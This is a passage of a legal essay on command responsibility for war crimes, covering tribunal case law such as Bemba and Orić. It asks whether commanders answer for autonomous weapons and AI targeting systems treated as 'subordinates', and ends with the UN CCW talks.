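As a commentary published by International Justice Monitor points out, the judges relied on the Blaškić trial judgment to interpret "should have known" without mentioning that the appeals chamber had rejected that part of it five years earlier. According to the commentary, the error is serious enough to cast doubt on everything in the decision about Bemba's knowledge.

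This criticism of the judges' research is fair, but it does less to undermine their conclusion. The Blaškić trial judges went wrong because they read negligence into the words "had reason to know". The Rome Statute is worded differently, and the prosecution in Blaškić had conceded that the two tests were not the same. The ICC's judges could have reached their result from the treaty's text and drafting history, as Amnesty did. Judges at the Rwanda tribunal had already said in 1999 that Article 28 placed "a more active duty" on military superiors.

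The interpretation has limited authority, though. The pre-trial judges sent Bemba to trial on the basis that he actually knew of the crimes, and the trial judges, as Buchan and Tsagourias note, did not address the interpretation. The appeals judges later acquitted him on other grounds. O'Sullivan's *New court, same division* treats the case as an example of continuing confusion about the doctrine.

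Amnesty has a strong argument for the duty to find out. The notice test depends on an army having a system for getting information to its commanders. A commander who fails to create one may benefit from that failure under the notice test, whereas "should have known" gives him a reason to build one and check that it works. Amnesty's standard is not strict liability, because it would still acquit a commander who had taken sufficient steps to stay informed and heard nothing.

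The objection from Blaškić's lawyers still applies. A commander who never thought about the risk could be convicted in connection with murder or even genocide because he was careless. Vuletić, in *Rethinking Command Responsibility in the Context of Emerging AI Weapons*, calls this unconscious negligence and notes that German and Croatian law make the negligent form of command responsibility a separate and less serious offence. That seems a better solution, because the commander is punished for his own carelessness. Article 28 makes no such distinction, so ICC judges would have to account for the difference in sentencing.

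### A general with two reports

Suppose a general receives two reports in March that soldiers from one battalion have shot villagers during searches, and he asks no questions. In April he sends the same battalion to search another village, where its soldiers shoot several more people. He has effective control of the battalion and could have removed it from the operation.

The table applies the main tests to the April killings, starting with the one strictest on the commander. The last column applies them to a variation in which the reports stop at a lower headquarters and the general never hears of them.

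| What the prosecution must prove | Where the test appears | The general receives both reports | The reports never reach him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should have known: a diligent commander would have found out | Toyoda (1949); Blaškić trial judgment (2000, rejected on appeal); Rome Statute, Article 28(a), as the ICC's pre-trial judges read it in Bemba (2009) | Met | Met if a diligent commander would have learned of them |
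| He had reason to know: his information was alarming enough to justify inquiry | Čelebići appeal (2001); Blaškić appeal (2004); Strugar appeal (2008) | Almost certainly met | Not met, unless the reports still count as "available" to him |
| He had information showing that crimes were likely | Strugar trial judgment (2005, rejected on appeal); close to the literal wording of Article 86(2) | Doubtful | Not met |
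| He actually knew | Medina (1971) | Probably not met | Not met |

It is doubtful that these facts meet the third test, because Strugar also knew of two earlier episodes and his trial judges did not think they made another likely enough. The facts probably do not meet the actual-knowledge test either, because two past killings do not prove that the general knew there would be a third. A court might still infer that he knew, for example if the battalion's officers had told him they intended to carry on as before.

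The table omits High Command because its standard depends on how serious the general's neglect was. Doing nothing after two reports of murder might well amount to acquiescence. Hostages is also hard to place, although its judges would certainly have rejected the general's plea that he hadn't read the reports.

The general could also be liable for failing to punish the March killings, even if the court acquitted him over those in April. His duty to act continues after a crime, and two reports are enough to require at least an investigation. The choice of test matters most when the reports never arrive, because then only "should have known" clearly exposes him to liability.

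### Crimes of the same kind

A commander's knowledge that his troops behaved badly does not by itself satisfy any of these tests. The leading case, which the IRMCT digest includes, is the 2003 appeal judgment on Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison in Bosnia where guards abused Muslim detainees. A severe beating is legally torture only if the person inflicting it has a prohibited purpose, such as punishing the victim. The appeals judges held that information about beatings would not give Krnojelac reason to know of torture unless he also had some information, even if only general, that pointed to such a purpose.

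Krnojelac had seen a guard beat a detainee as punishment for trying to escape. He also knew that the prison held the men because they were Muslims and that guards were mistreating them, and interrogations there were frequent. The judges found this alarming enough for him to investigate whether other detainees had been tortured too. Similarly, a superior is responsible for genocide by his subordinates only if he knew, or had reason to know, of their genocidal intent, although judges usually infer this from the circumstances.

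If the two reports to the general had been about looting, they would not on their own have given him reason to know that the battalion would murder villagers. Under "should have known", the reports need not point to murder, because the prosecution can rely on what he would have learned by asking. But Article 28 refers to "such crimes", so the prosecution would still have to show that a diligent commander would have discovered the killings or the danger of them, and not just the looting.

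The information also has to concern the superior's own subordinates. In Bagilishema, the appeals judges distinguished between knowing that massacres were taking place across Rwanda and having information that the mayor's own men might commit crimes.

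## The view that an AI system can count as a subordinate

All of these tests assume that the superior has subordinates who commit crimes. The boldest proposal is that a machine could be one of those subordinates. A commander would then have to supervise an autonomous weapon much as he supervises a platoon, and he could go to prison if he should have known what it was about to do and did nothing.

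Suppose a colonel releases a program into the enemy's computer networks to disable air defences. The program selects its own targets. It mistakes a hospital's network for part of the air-defence system and shuts it down, and patients die. A week earlier, a technician had told the colonel that the program made the same error in an exercise, but the colonel did not follow up. He did not want to attack a hospital or know that the program would, so he probably lacks the intent and knowledge that most war crimes require. If he had ignored a similar warning about a violent lieutenant who then murdered prisoners, he would face a serious risk of criminal liability.

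### Inside the chain of command

Buchan and Tsagourias base their argument on how armies are organised, and do not claim that an autonomous cyber weapon is a moral agent. A commander plans, follows and corrects an operation through a system of command and control, made up of people, equipment, legal authority and processes such as training. A soldier makes his own decisions, but his orders and training limit them. In their view, an autonomous cyber weapon may likewise act alone and even learn, but its programming and mission restrict it, and a commander can usually monitor or withdraw it. They think a soldier is a subordinate because he works within such a system, and that a weapon can be one for the same reason.

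They distinguish two levels of command. At the macro level, a commander maintains the general framework that keeps his subordinates within the law and their orders. At the micro level, he uses that framework to deal with a particular subordinate or situation. For the colonel, macro-level command would include having the program tested, limiting the networks it can enter and making sure it reports back. Micro-level command would mean noticing that it had reached the hospital and halting it. The second depends on the first, because he can halt the program only if somebody has already built a way to do so. Commanders control soldiers by personal, physical and institutional means, and weapons by technical ones.

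A general does not control each shot his riflemen fire, and much of his control comes from what he did beforehand. This helps answer the objection that nobody can control a decision made in milliseconds. But for Buchan and Tsagourias, programming a weapon well is not enough, because the commander's duty to control it continues after launch. They also concede that his control becomes doubtful if the weapon is too fast to supervise, sends back more data than he can use, or enters a network where he cannot reach it. A court would have to decide such cases on their facts.

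The ICC's trial judges in Bemba listed signs of effective control, including the power to issue orders, ensure compliance and withdraw forces from the field. Buchan and Tsagourias find that most of the list applies to cyber weapons. They also argue that soldiers' disobedience is evidence that their commander lacks control, but that when a weapon carries out an order in an unexpected way, this is an error rather than disobedience, so the commander may still control it.

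They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon, which pursues a goal outside the framework of command. In their view, the commander has no effective control over such a weapon and so cannot be liable. This seems too lenient. Soldiers who murder prisoners are usually pursuing a goal outside their orders too, and their captain is still responsible if he could have stopped or punished them. A better test would be whether the commander could still have shut the weapon down.

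### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy apply the idea to software that only advises. They argue that a decision-support system such as Lavender is more than a weapon, because it shapes decisions within the chain of command. By the time an officer sees a list of targets, the software has excluded most alternatives. They therefore want commanders to treat such systems as "digital subordinates", and they adapt a commander's three traditional duties to software.

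Training subordinates becomes designing, testing and updating the system. The people responsible must program it to distinguish civilians from fighters and to respect proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They must test it under controlled conditions and correct errors and biases. The duty to intervene becomes a duty to monitor the system in real time and be able to override or stop it, although Scharf and Bazzy admit that the system's speed and opacity can make this difficult.

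Discipline is harder to apply to an AI system. Investigators could use the system's records to reconstruct how it reached a recommendation, but Scharf and Bazzy say that any discipline should fall on its "human counterpart", because the software is not sentient and does not make decisions autonomously. That is sensible, but it leaves the word "subordinate" with much less meaning. When a captain disciplines a corporal, the corporal is the subordinate who did wrong, whereas here the subordinate is software and the person facing discipline is an operator or a developer. If that person serves under the commander and committed a crime, ordinary command responsibility already applies.

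Calling an AI system a subordinate may still be useful in practice. Officers know that they should not accept a subordinate's assurances without question, and Scharf and Bazzy want them to be equally critical of a system's recommendations. An army could adopt that attitude by changing its training manuals, but convicting someone for failing to adopt it would take more than that.

Scharf and Bazzy look to judges because they expect governments to resist a new treaty that restricts their militaries, and they report that experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them. These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty is coming soon, but they do not show that judges have the power to do what a treaty would.

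### Developers and procurement officers as commanders

Scharf and Bazzy go further and argue that the chain of command no longer runs only through military ranks. Developers, procurement officers and operators each have authority over a different layer of the system, so courts could treat all of them as de facto commanders. For example, a programmer whose biased training data leads a system to mistake civilians for fighters may affect a strike more than the officer who approves it.

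He may well do so, but this is an argument about influence, and Buchan and Tsagourias point out that international courts have consistently refused to treat even strong influence as effective control. A procurement officer who bought a targeting system two years ago and now buys trucks contributed to every strike that relied on it, but he cannot stop any of them. The same is true of a developer whose company delivered the finished software and has no further access to it.

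A developer who monitors the system during operations, and can block a target or withdraw a faulty model overnight, has a much better claim to be in control. Buchan and Tsagourias accept something like this only in very exceptional circumstances, when a programmer outside the chain of command might share control with the commander because he makes the final programming decisions and the commander relies on them without question. Programmers inside the chain normally just support the commander, since they do not decide when to deploy the weapon or what it should attack. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use, so the two leading defences of machine subordinates disagree about who the superiors are.

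A further difficulty is that war crimes must be connected to an armed conflict, and a post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC notes that programmers will probably have finished their work before the conflict begins. A company's employees would also usually be civilians, for whom the Rome Statute has a more demanding test of knowledge, and it is unclear how an air force colonel could discipline a software contractor's employee.

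Accessory liability suits developers better than command responsibility does. Scharf and Bazzy also propose it, calling the AI system a "digital co-perpetrator." They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel who supplied weapons and other support for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed significantly to a group's crimes.

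However, Katanga's fighters were people who committed murder. If officers use a targeting system to commit war crimes, a developer who knowingly helps them may be an accessory under existing law, without the software being treated as a co-perpetrator. If the officers made a mistake, it is unclear what crime the developer helped commit. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest at one point that accessories could include people who only "should have known" what they were contributing to. Katanga's conviction does not support that, because he knew what he was contributing to.

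### A weapon is no subordinate

Spadaro rejects the whole analogy. She observes that commanders can replace, withdraw and restrict any weapon, yet nobody considers a mortar a subordinate. Supporters of the analogy would presumably reply that a mortar, unlike an autonomous system, does not choose its targets.

That reply creates a problem for Buchan and Tsagourias. They are most confident about a commander's control when the code limits a weapon to specific targets, networks and periods, which makes its behaviour more predictable but also makes it more like a mortar. A weapon with wide discretion in a changing environment is more like a soldier, but the evidence that the commander controls it is weaker. A machine that had wide discretion and reliably obeyed an order to stop would avoid this problem.

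Spadaro has a stronger argument from the wording of the treaties. Additional Protocol I describes a commander's duties towards members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control". The Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and a leading commentary interprets "forces" as organised armed forces, groups and units under responsible command. A computer program does not fit easily into any of these categories.

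She also draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro's account of delegation. An officer can delegate authority over the use of force to another responsible person, whom he then has a duty to oversee. He cannot delegate it to a machine, because a machine cannot take on the responsibility that comes with it. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Spadaro quotes, puts people and weapons "on different levels", as subjects and objects of the law, however sophisticated the weapon becomes. The analogy's appeal is still understandable. In a study Spadaro mentions, staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

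Some of her other arguments are less convincing. She calls the Bemba list largely "anthropocentric" because it includes promotion, discipline and shared ideology. But the judges offered these factors as indications, and a court doesn't have to find all of them. She also argues that a commander cannot have effective control over something he cannot punish or refer to a prosecutor, but the usual definition requires the ability to prevent *or* punish. If the colonel could have stopped the program before it reached the hospital, his inability to court-martial it afterwards should not matter much. Yamashita was convicted even though his lawyers stressed that he could not discipline the naval troops in Manila.

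Under existing law, though, the wording is probably enough to settle the question in Spadaro's favour. The treaties' drafters were writing about people in charge of other people, and a defendant could fairly object if a court adopted a different meaning for the first time at his trial.

### What crime did the machine commit?

A more serious problem is that command responsibility still requires an underlying crime, even if a court accepts that the program is a subordinate. Attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attack on them is intentional, and a program does not have a guilty mind in any sense that criminal law now recognises.

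The best-known authority on this requirement is the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander in Srebrenica while Serb forces were besieging the town. Between December 1992 and March 1993, guards and outsiders beat Serb prisoners there, some to death. In 2006 the trial judges convicted Orić of failing to prevent this and sentenced him to two years in prison. They connected him to the crimes through the military police, which was responsible for the prisoners, and in particular through its commander, Atif Krdžić. They did not find that the killers themselves were Orić's subordinates.

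The ICTY's appeals judgment in *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2008) says that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the subordinate "is criminally responsible". IRMCT's *Subordinate's criminal responsibility*, a digest entry, reproduces the passage, which cites four earlier appeal judgments. The appeal judges then considered what Krdžić, the subordinate in the case, was guilty of. The trial judges had not found that he controlled the guards, so he was not liable as their commander. He had stayed away from the cells, so he had not encouraged the killers by standing by. His absence "coincided" with more killings, but the trial judges had not found that it substantially affected those killings or that he knew it was helping the killers.

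The appeals judges concluded that they could not tell what Krdžić was supposed to have done, and that the trial judges' failure to decide this invalidated Orić's conviction. They also found that the trial judges had wrongly asked whether Orić knew about the crimes in the cells, instead of whether he knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's criminal conduct. The appeals judges overturned the entire conviction because, as the ICTY explained when it announced the result, all of it rested on command responsibility.

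Orić's case is a serious obstacle to this view, although it did not involve machines and the decision does not bind the ICC. Someone had certainly killed Serb prisoners, but the appeals judges would not uphold Orić's conviction without a culpable subordinate to connect him to their deaths. In the colonel's case, the only candidate for that subordinate is the program. The appeals judges were dealing with a trial judgment that left out essential findings, however, and had no reason to consider a subordinate who was incapable of guilt.

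### Can there be a crime without a guilty mind?

Buchan and Tsagourias offer two answers, the first of which is that a cyber weapon might have the required mental state. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. They argue that a weapon can detect circumstances and that its code can make it virtually certain that an attack will destroy the target. Spadaro replies that this treats an operational capability as a guilty mind, although the purpose of requiring a guilty mind is to identify somebody to blame.

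The first answer also fails in the cases that matter most. The colonel's program classified the hospital's network as a military one. If its classifications count as knowledge, it "knew" it was attacking a military target and made an honest mistake. On this approach, there would be a crime only if the program had correctly identified the hospital and attacked it anyway.

Buchan and Tsagourias prefer their second answer, that the underlying crime requires only the prohibited act. They separate the wrongful act of attacking civilians from the culpability of whoever did it. A machine can perform the act, and the court can then look for fault in the commander. One source they cite for this definition, a passage of the Orić trial judgment that refers to the prosecution's brief, is weak authority, but they also give several arguments for the definition.

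They argue that a commander must act before a crime is complete, and often before anyone knows who will commit it or with what intent. This is true of his duty to act, but a court decides on his liability later, when it can ask whether a crime took place. They also note that he need not know the perpetrators' identities, citing the Orić appeal. In the same paragraph, however, the court adds that the existence of culpable subordinates must still be established for the superior to be liable. They add that courts have applied command responsibility to every form of participation in a crime and to incomplete crimes, but those cases also involved a person with a guilty mind.

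Their argument about excuses is better. If a mentally ill soldier kills civilians, a court may find him not to blame, but his commander could still be responsible for failing to stop him. Chantal Meloni, a scholar of the doctrine whom Spadaro cites, agrees that such an excuse does not necessarily clear the superior. This suggests that the Orić formula is too broad if it means the subordinate must always be punishable.

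The mentally ill soldier may have fired at civilians deliberately. The excuse concerns whether anyone can blame him for it, so his case does not show that a subordinate needs no mental state at all. Spadaro adds that excuses apply to people in exceptional circumstances, while machines always lack the required mental state.

The second answer is also too broad. Suppose a lieutenant had carried out the attack by hand and made the same honest mistake about the hospital. He would have performed the prohibited act without the required intent, and so committed no war crime. Under existing law, his colonel would not be liable as his superior, even if the colonel had neglected the lieutenant's training. If the act alone were enough, negligent commanders could be liable for soldiers' honest mistakes as well as for machines' errors. Some people might welcome that, but it would be a major change in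 the law of war.

### Acting through an innocent person

Another possible reply comes from Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, which covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". If an officer gets a small child to carry a bomb into a market, the officer is guilty of the killings even though the child is not. Buchan and Tsagourias mention the provision when discussing direct liability, and a supporter of their view might ask why a machine could not take the child's place.

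The article refers to another person. Rethinking SLIC describes how the ICC's judges have explained the rule by saying that the accused controls the will of the direct perpetrator, which is hard to apply to something that has no will in the relevant sense. A more basic difficulty is that the rule looks for a guilty mind in the person giving the instructions. The officer with the bomb intended to kill, but the colonel did not intend to attack a hospital, so the comparison does not change his liability. If he had intended it, the prosecutor would not need the comparison, because the program would have been his weapon.

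### An offence of the superior's own

The most promising reply is that the colonel is guilty of his own neglect, so the program's state of mind is irrelevant. This reply depends on an old dispute about whether command responsibility makes a superior a party to his subordinates' crimes or is a separate offence. Van der Wilt (2021), in *Justice in Extreme Cases Symposium*, summarises the case for a separate offence: it seems wrong to hold someone responsible for the gravest crimes when the mental requirement is so thin. The international lawyer Yoram Dinstein, quoted in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, says that the doctrine is "all about dereliction of duty". The legal theorist Darryl Robinson defends the opposing view that the commander is an accessory.

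The duty to punish is a good argument for treating command responsibility as a separate offence. As Buchan and Tsagourias point out, a commander who fails to punish a massacre cannot have caused it, because it had already happened. It is therefore odd to call him a participant in it. Supporters of the accessory view can answer that Article 28 requires the crimes to result from his failure to exercise control, so his neglect must have contributed to them in some way.

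Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen addressed the dispute in a declaration attached to the Orić appeal judgment, although the court left it undecided. He did not think a commander commits his soldiers' crimes, since no commander could physically commit a thousand rapes in a day. He agreed with the Halilović trial judges that the soldiers' crimes matter only in judging how grave the commander's own failure was.

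Shahabuddeen's theory helps the colonel's prosecutor less than it first appears, because an offence of failing to control subordinates who commit crimes still requires a subordinate to have committed one. Orić's conviction was overturned because there was no finding that his subordinate was guilty. Shahabuddeen did not dissent from that decision, so he evidently saw no conflict between requiring such a finding and his own theory. His approach to sentencing also depends on the subordinate's crime. If the subordinate is a program that has committed no crime, the judge has nothing to measure the colonel's punishment against.

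The theory would also create new problems at the ICC. Neglect of duty is not one of the crimes the court can try. And if Article 28 creates an offence, it is harder to argue that the article falls outside the Rome Statute's ban on extending the definition of crimes by analogy. Buchan and Tsagourias need command responsibility to be a separate offence so that the machine's innocence does not matter, but this makes it riskier to rely on an analogy between machines and soldiers.

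The dispute also affects commanders who inherit a weapon. In 2003, in a case involving Amir Kubura, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that an officer could not be liable for failing to punish crimes committed before he took command. Two judges, including Shahabuddeen, dissented. By the time of the Orić appeal, Shahabuddeen thought that most judges now agreed with the dissent, but he declined to help overturn the decision so soon after dissenting from it. Buchan and Tsagourias side with the dissenters. They think an officer who learns that a weapon killed civilians under his predecessor should have it reassessed, reprogrammed or taken out of service. That would be a sensible rule for software, which can stay in use through many changes of command, but it conflicts with the 2003 decision.

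### What existing law covers

Spadaro accepts that a superior can still be liable under command responsibility for the crimes of an operator, programmer or developer who is his subordinate. She thinks that his duty to prevent their crimes when they use autonomous weapons means, for example, that he should make sure operators know how a weapon can malfunction and how to deactivate it. He should also understand the weapon well enough to judge whether they can use it lawfully. Buchan and Tsagourias describe many of the same precautions, which do not depend on calling the weapon a subordinate.

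The first time a weapon unexpectedly hits civilians, the operator may have committed no crime, in which case neither has his superior. After that, Spadaro argues, both are on notice. If the operator uses the faulty weapon again with the mental state the crime requires, and the superior knew or should have known that he would, the superior can be liable for failing to prevent the crime. The superior may have to order the weapon out of use until it is fixed.

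This route covers few cases at the ICC. An operator who knows that a weapon failed once knows that it might fail again, but the court normally requires virtual certainty about the consequences. He may therefore be reckless without being guilty of a war crime, which protects his superior too. The route covers more cases under Additional Protocol I, because the ICRC's commentary interprets "wilfully" attacking civilians to include recklessness. A national court applying that standard might convict an operator whom the ICC would acquit, and then consider whether his commander is also liable.

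The colonel had no such operator. He ignored a warning and released the program himself, and the program carried out the remaining steps. A court would have to accept two things to convict him by treating the program as his subordinate: that software belongs to his "forces" and that a crime can exist without anyone's intent. Both are proposals for new law, as is the idea that developers and procurement officers are commanders merely because they influenced the system.

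Spadaro notes that states could make such changes by amending the Rome Statute, by adopting another treaty, or gradually through their own military manuals and penal codes. She doubts that they should, because she fears a rule under which anyone "in putative control" of a machine is always liable for what it does, which would violate the principle of no punishment without fault.

A well-drafted reform could meet that objection by requiring proof that the commander was seriously careless, for instance because he ignored a test report, and by giving him a lower sentence than a murderer. A legislature could model it on the lesser offence of negligent command responsibility in German and Croatian law. It would have to explain why a commander should face prison for a machine's error when he would not for a badly trained lieutenant's honest mistake. One possible reason is that a single defect can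 cause the same error in every copy of the software. But under such a law the prosecutor would need to prove only the commander's carelessness and the resulting harm, and would have no reason to call the program a subordinate.

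## The view that commanders already answer for the decision to deploy

A prosecutor could leave the program's status aside and look at what the colonel did. He released the program despite a technician's warning that it mistook a hospital for air defences. Many lawyers think he should answer for that decision. An autonomous weapon is still a weapon, even if it picks its own targets, and the people who deploy it have to use it lawfully, as they do with artillery.

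Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that humans remain responsible even when no human controls a particular attack, because they decide how to program the system and whether to use it. Charles Dunlap, a law professor and retired US Air Force general, put more weight on what the commander understands. Overcash's *Who's to Blame* quotes a 2016 article in which Dunlap says that a commander must have "a reasonable understanding" of the weapon and of how it will work in the situation at hand, and must reasonably believe that using it would comply with the law of war. So a commander who did not know what the weapon would do is not necessarily excused, because he should not have launched it if he could not form a reasonable view of how it would behave.

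Overcash uses this to choose among the people an investigator might blame. The operator who launches the weapon may have no say in when, where or against whom it uses force. A dozen programmers, designers and data labellers may have contributed to the fault, and it may be impossible to tell which of them caused it. Overcash therefore settles on the commander, arguing that his duty to understand the weapon makes him responsible for problems with its programming too.

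This goes further than Dunlap's standard. If a contractor hid bad test results, a commander who carefully read the published ones had a reasonable but mistaken understanding of the weapon. The difficulty of finding the guilty programmer does not justify convicting someone else.

The weapon view is attractive because it avoids the problem that defeated the case against Orić. Nobody has to show that a machine committed a crime, because any crime would be the commander's own.

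### Two routes to the commander

Suppose a major has a drone that targets armoured vehicles. She launches it over a market road, knowing it will also attack the civilian buses there. She has carried out an unlawful attack, and a prosecutor can charge her with it directly.

Now suppose that a lieutenant launches the drone over the same road with the same knowledge, and that the major let him keep the drone despite having reports that he had done this before. This is the ordinary command responsibility that Spadaro accepts, in which a human subordinate has committed a war crime.

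When the major launches the drone herself, the prosecutor must prove her own intent or knowledge. When the lieutenant launches it, the prosecutor must prove the lieutenant's guilty mind, but for the major it is enough at the ICC that she should have known. The lower threshold that makes command responsibility attractive therefore applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime. Neither route covers a major who carelessly launches a badly tested drone herself, with no idea that it will attack buses.

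Miller, a US Army lawyer, distinguishes a commander's liability for her own violations from her liability for her subordinates' crimes, but he sometimes conflates the two. He writes that a commander may be criminally liable if she failed to take the measures needed to prevent an autonomous weapon's "inappropriate use of force", and he cites Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I, which concerns breaches by subordinates. If no human subordinate did anything wrong, the article can apply only if the weapon counts as a subordinate, which is the digital-subordinate proposal.

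### The surprised commander

Critics of the weapon view concentrate on the careless major. The criminal lawyer Marta Bo points out that an accident involving military AI falls outside the definitions of war crimes when nobody intended or knew of the harm. ICC judges have read the crime of attacking civilians as requiring direct intent. The crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires the attacker to know that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. A commander whose weapon does something she did not expect has neither state of mind.

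The colonel is in a slightly worse position than the major because somebody had warned him. But he was warned only of a risk, and knowing of a risk is probably not enough at the ICC, as with Spadaro's reckless operator.

Dunlap's duty to understand the weapon is still real. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. An officer who launches a weapon he does not understand has probably breached that rule, and his state may have to make reparation. His own army may also punish him. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence. However, the Rome Statute does not list a failure to take precautions as a war crime. Supporters of this view who write that the commander is already "accountable" often do not distinguish between a breach of the law of war, a disciplinary offence and a war crime, and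 only the last could bring him before the International Criminal Court.

It may also be unclear whose attack it was. Bo cites the international lawyer Paola Gaeta, who questions whether an attack caused by a system's failure is the commander's act. The objection seems weak for a drone that flies for twenty minutes after launch, since we treat a missile strike as the act of whoever fired the missile. It is stronger for a weapon that someone switched on in March and that strikes a bus in June, when a different commander is in charge.

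Bo expects prosecutions to increasingly concern failures to supervise, because people who work with such systems will mostly supervise them. She also expects courts to ask whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk, instead of whether he intended the harm. These changes would close much of the gap, but they are predictions. When she wrote, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

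### Is the gap any worse than before?

Kevin Jon Heller accepts that some commanders will go unpunished when an autonomous weapon does something they did not expect, but he denies that this is a good objection to such weapons. In a 2023 article, which Bo answers in the same journal, he observes that in any long war a normally reliable cruise missile will at some point malfunction and kill civilians. The soldier who fired it is not a criminal unless he suspected that this might happen, and neither is a soldier who makes an honest mistake about a target. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create a worrying gap in responsibility only if it is larger than the one that exists when states use human soldiers alone.

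He expects it to be smaller. Soldiers get angry, cling to their first impression of a target and trust information they should question. A machine without these weaknesses should attack the wrong target less often, and so cause fewer deaths for which nobody answers.

Bo first replies that the comparison is hard to make. Armies mostly plan to combine people with machines, so there will seldom be separate human and machine error rates to compare. With a system like Lavender, which relies on assumptions that people built into it, it makes little sense to ask whether the software or the analyst who approved the target made the mistake. Even where the comparison is possible in principle, good figures for human error are lacking. A weapon's accuracy in testing also depends on the test data, and may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a different town or against an enemy who has changed tactics.

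She also argues that the existing gap is partly a choice. The law was written mainly to punish intended harm, and governments have shown little will to pursue unintended harm. She quotes work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in ordinary air strikes. The officer who estimates casualties feels the commander pushed him towards an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes he relied on good information and stayed within the permitted limits. When civilians die, each can blame the other's work. AI adds more people and layers to this process.

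Heller still seems right about the individual case. If a commander tested her weapon properly and it then failed in a way nobody could have predicted, acquitting her is not a defect in the law. But his test should count deaths as well as errors. An army that halves its rate of mistakes but carries out ten times as many strikes will, other things being equal, kill five times as many people by mistake. Bo thinks the speed and scale of AI targeting make this kind of problem more likely. Heller's argument also does little to excuse the colonel, whose case resembles that of a soldier who *did* suspect that the missile might malfunction.

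Bo's reply creates a difficulty for Overcash as well. Bo cites aviation research which found that as automated systems took over more of the flying, people kept blaming the pilot when something went wrong. A rule that always holds the commander responsible could repeat that pattern.

### Miller's test for meaningful human control

Miller's main proposal concerns the design of weapons more than the punishment of officers. Diplomats had argued for years about "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Some governments took it to require a human decision on every shot, while the United States thought the phrase obscured the real problems and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". Miller argues that control over an autonomous weapon is meaningful if it lets a commander do her existing job, which is to control the operation rather than each pull of the trigger. She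 does this through rules of engagement, limits on place and time, lists of protected sites and requirements for senior approval.

He derives three requirements from this. The commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and to explain this to her forces. She must be able to limit at least when and where it operates. When the weapon does something unexpected, the army must be able to find out why.

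His main example is an autonomous weapon that destroys tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a human would. Enemy tanks use the main roads, which also run through towns. The commander can confine the weapon to stretches of road far from any town, use it when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. She can send her helicopters to the towns, because human pilots are better at telling the enemy from everyone else. To use the weapon nearer to the houses, she may need to program in areas where it cannot fire. In the town itself, she may need a person to supervise it.

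The control a commander must exercise thus depends on the weapon's record and on where she sends it. If tests showed that it made far fewer mistakes than people do, Miller thinks the commander might need only minimal controls, and that choosing the weapon could even count as a precaution to protect civilians.

A commander can't supervise a weapon if the enemy jams the link. Miller would have her decide beforehand what the weapon does when it loses contact. It may continue attacking if she could lawfully have used it unsupervised; otherwise, it must stop. This deals with much of the problem Yamashita's case raised about forces cut off from their commander, because she decides while she still can.

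Miller admits that a weapon may do something unforeseeable despite every precaution, and that the commander is then not liable. He compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. Like Spadaro, he thinks that the first incident puts everyone on notice, so in his view the behaviour can be unforeseeable only once. The first incident also triggers a duty to investigate. Michael Meier, a US Army legal adviser whom Miller interviewed, said that it all comes down to "whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable."

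"Only once" is too optimistic. A weapon might mistake a bus for a tank in heavy snow and, a year later, a combine harvester for a tank in dust. Whether the first incident gave commanders notice of the second depends on what investigators learned about the cause, and Miller concedes that it may be difficult or impossible to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. If so, he says, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. That is a demanding conclusion for a proposal otherwise favorable to autonomous weapons. It also assumes that commanders can learn enough about such systems to set sensible limits, which the political theorist Heather Roff doubts.

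Meier's test is a good guide for an officer deciding whether to launch, but it tests for negligence, and being unreasonably confident does not amount to intent. Miller's requirements reduce the problem of the surprised commander by making surprises rarer and leaving a record of them. A commander who has read the investigators' report can no longer claim she had never heard of the fault. But she may still know only that the weapon fails in one attack out of fifty, and the ICC would probably treat that as awareness of a risk rather than knowledge.

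### Command language in the UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of a new instrument.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) adopted much of the weapon view. It stated that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It also said that states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

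Each of Miller's requirements had a counterpart in this draft, although nothing in it shows that the diplomats took them from him. The draft said that states should test the weapons and train people so that those in the chain of command understood the weapons' capabilities and limits. States should also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. They had to be able to investigate incidents that might involve violations. Miller's duty to investigate is wider, because he would include any unexpected action, even one that hurt nobody. The error the colonel's technician noticed in the exercise would probably not have triggered an investigation under the draft.

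The draft mostly used "should" in its provisions on understanding and limits, and used "must" in those on accountability and investigation. It did, however, flatly prohibit using a weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. All of the text was provisional until the group agreed on the whole.

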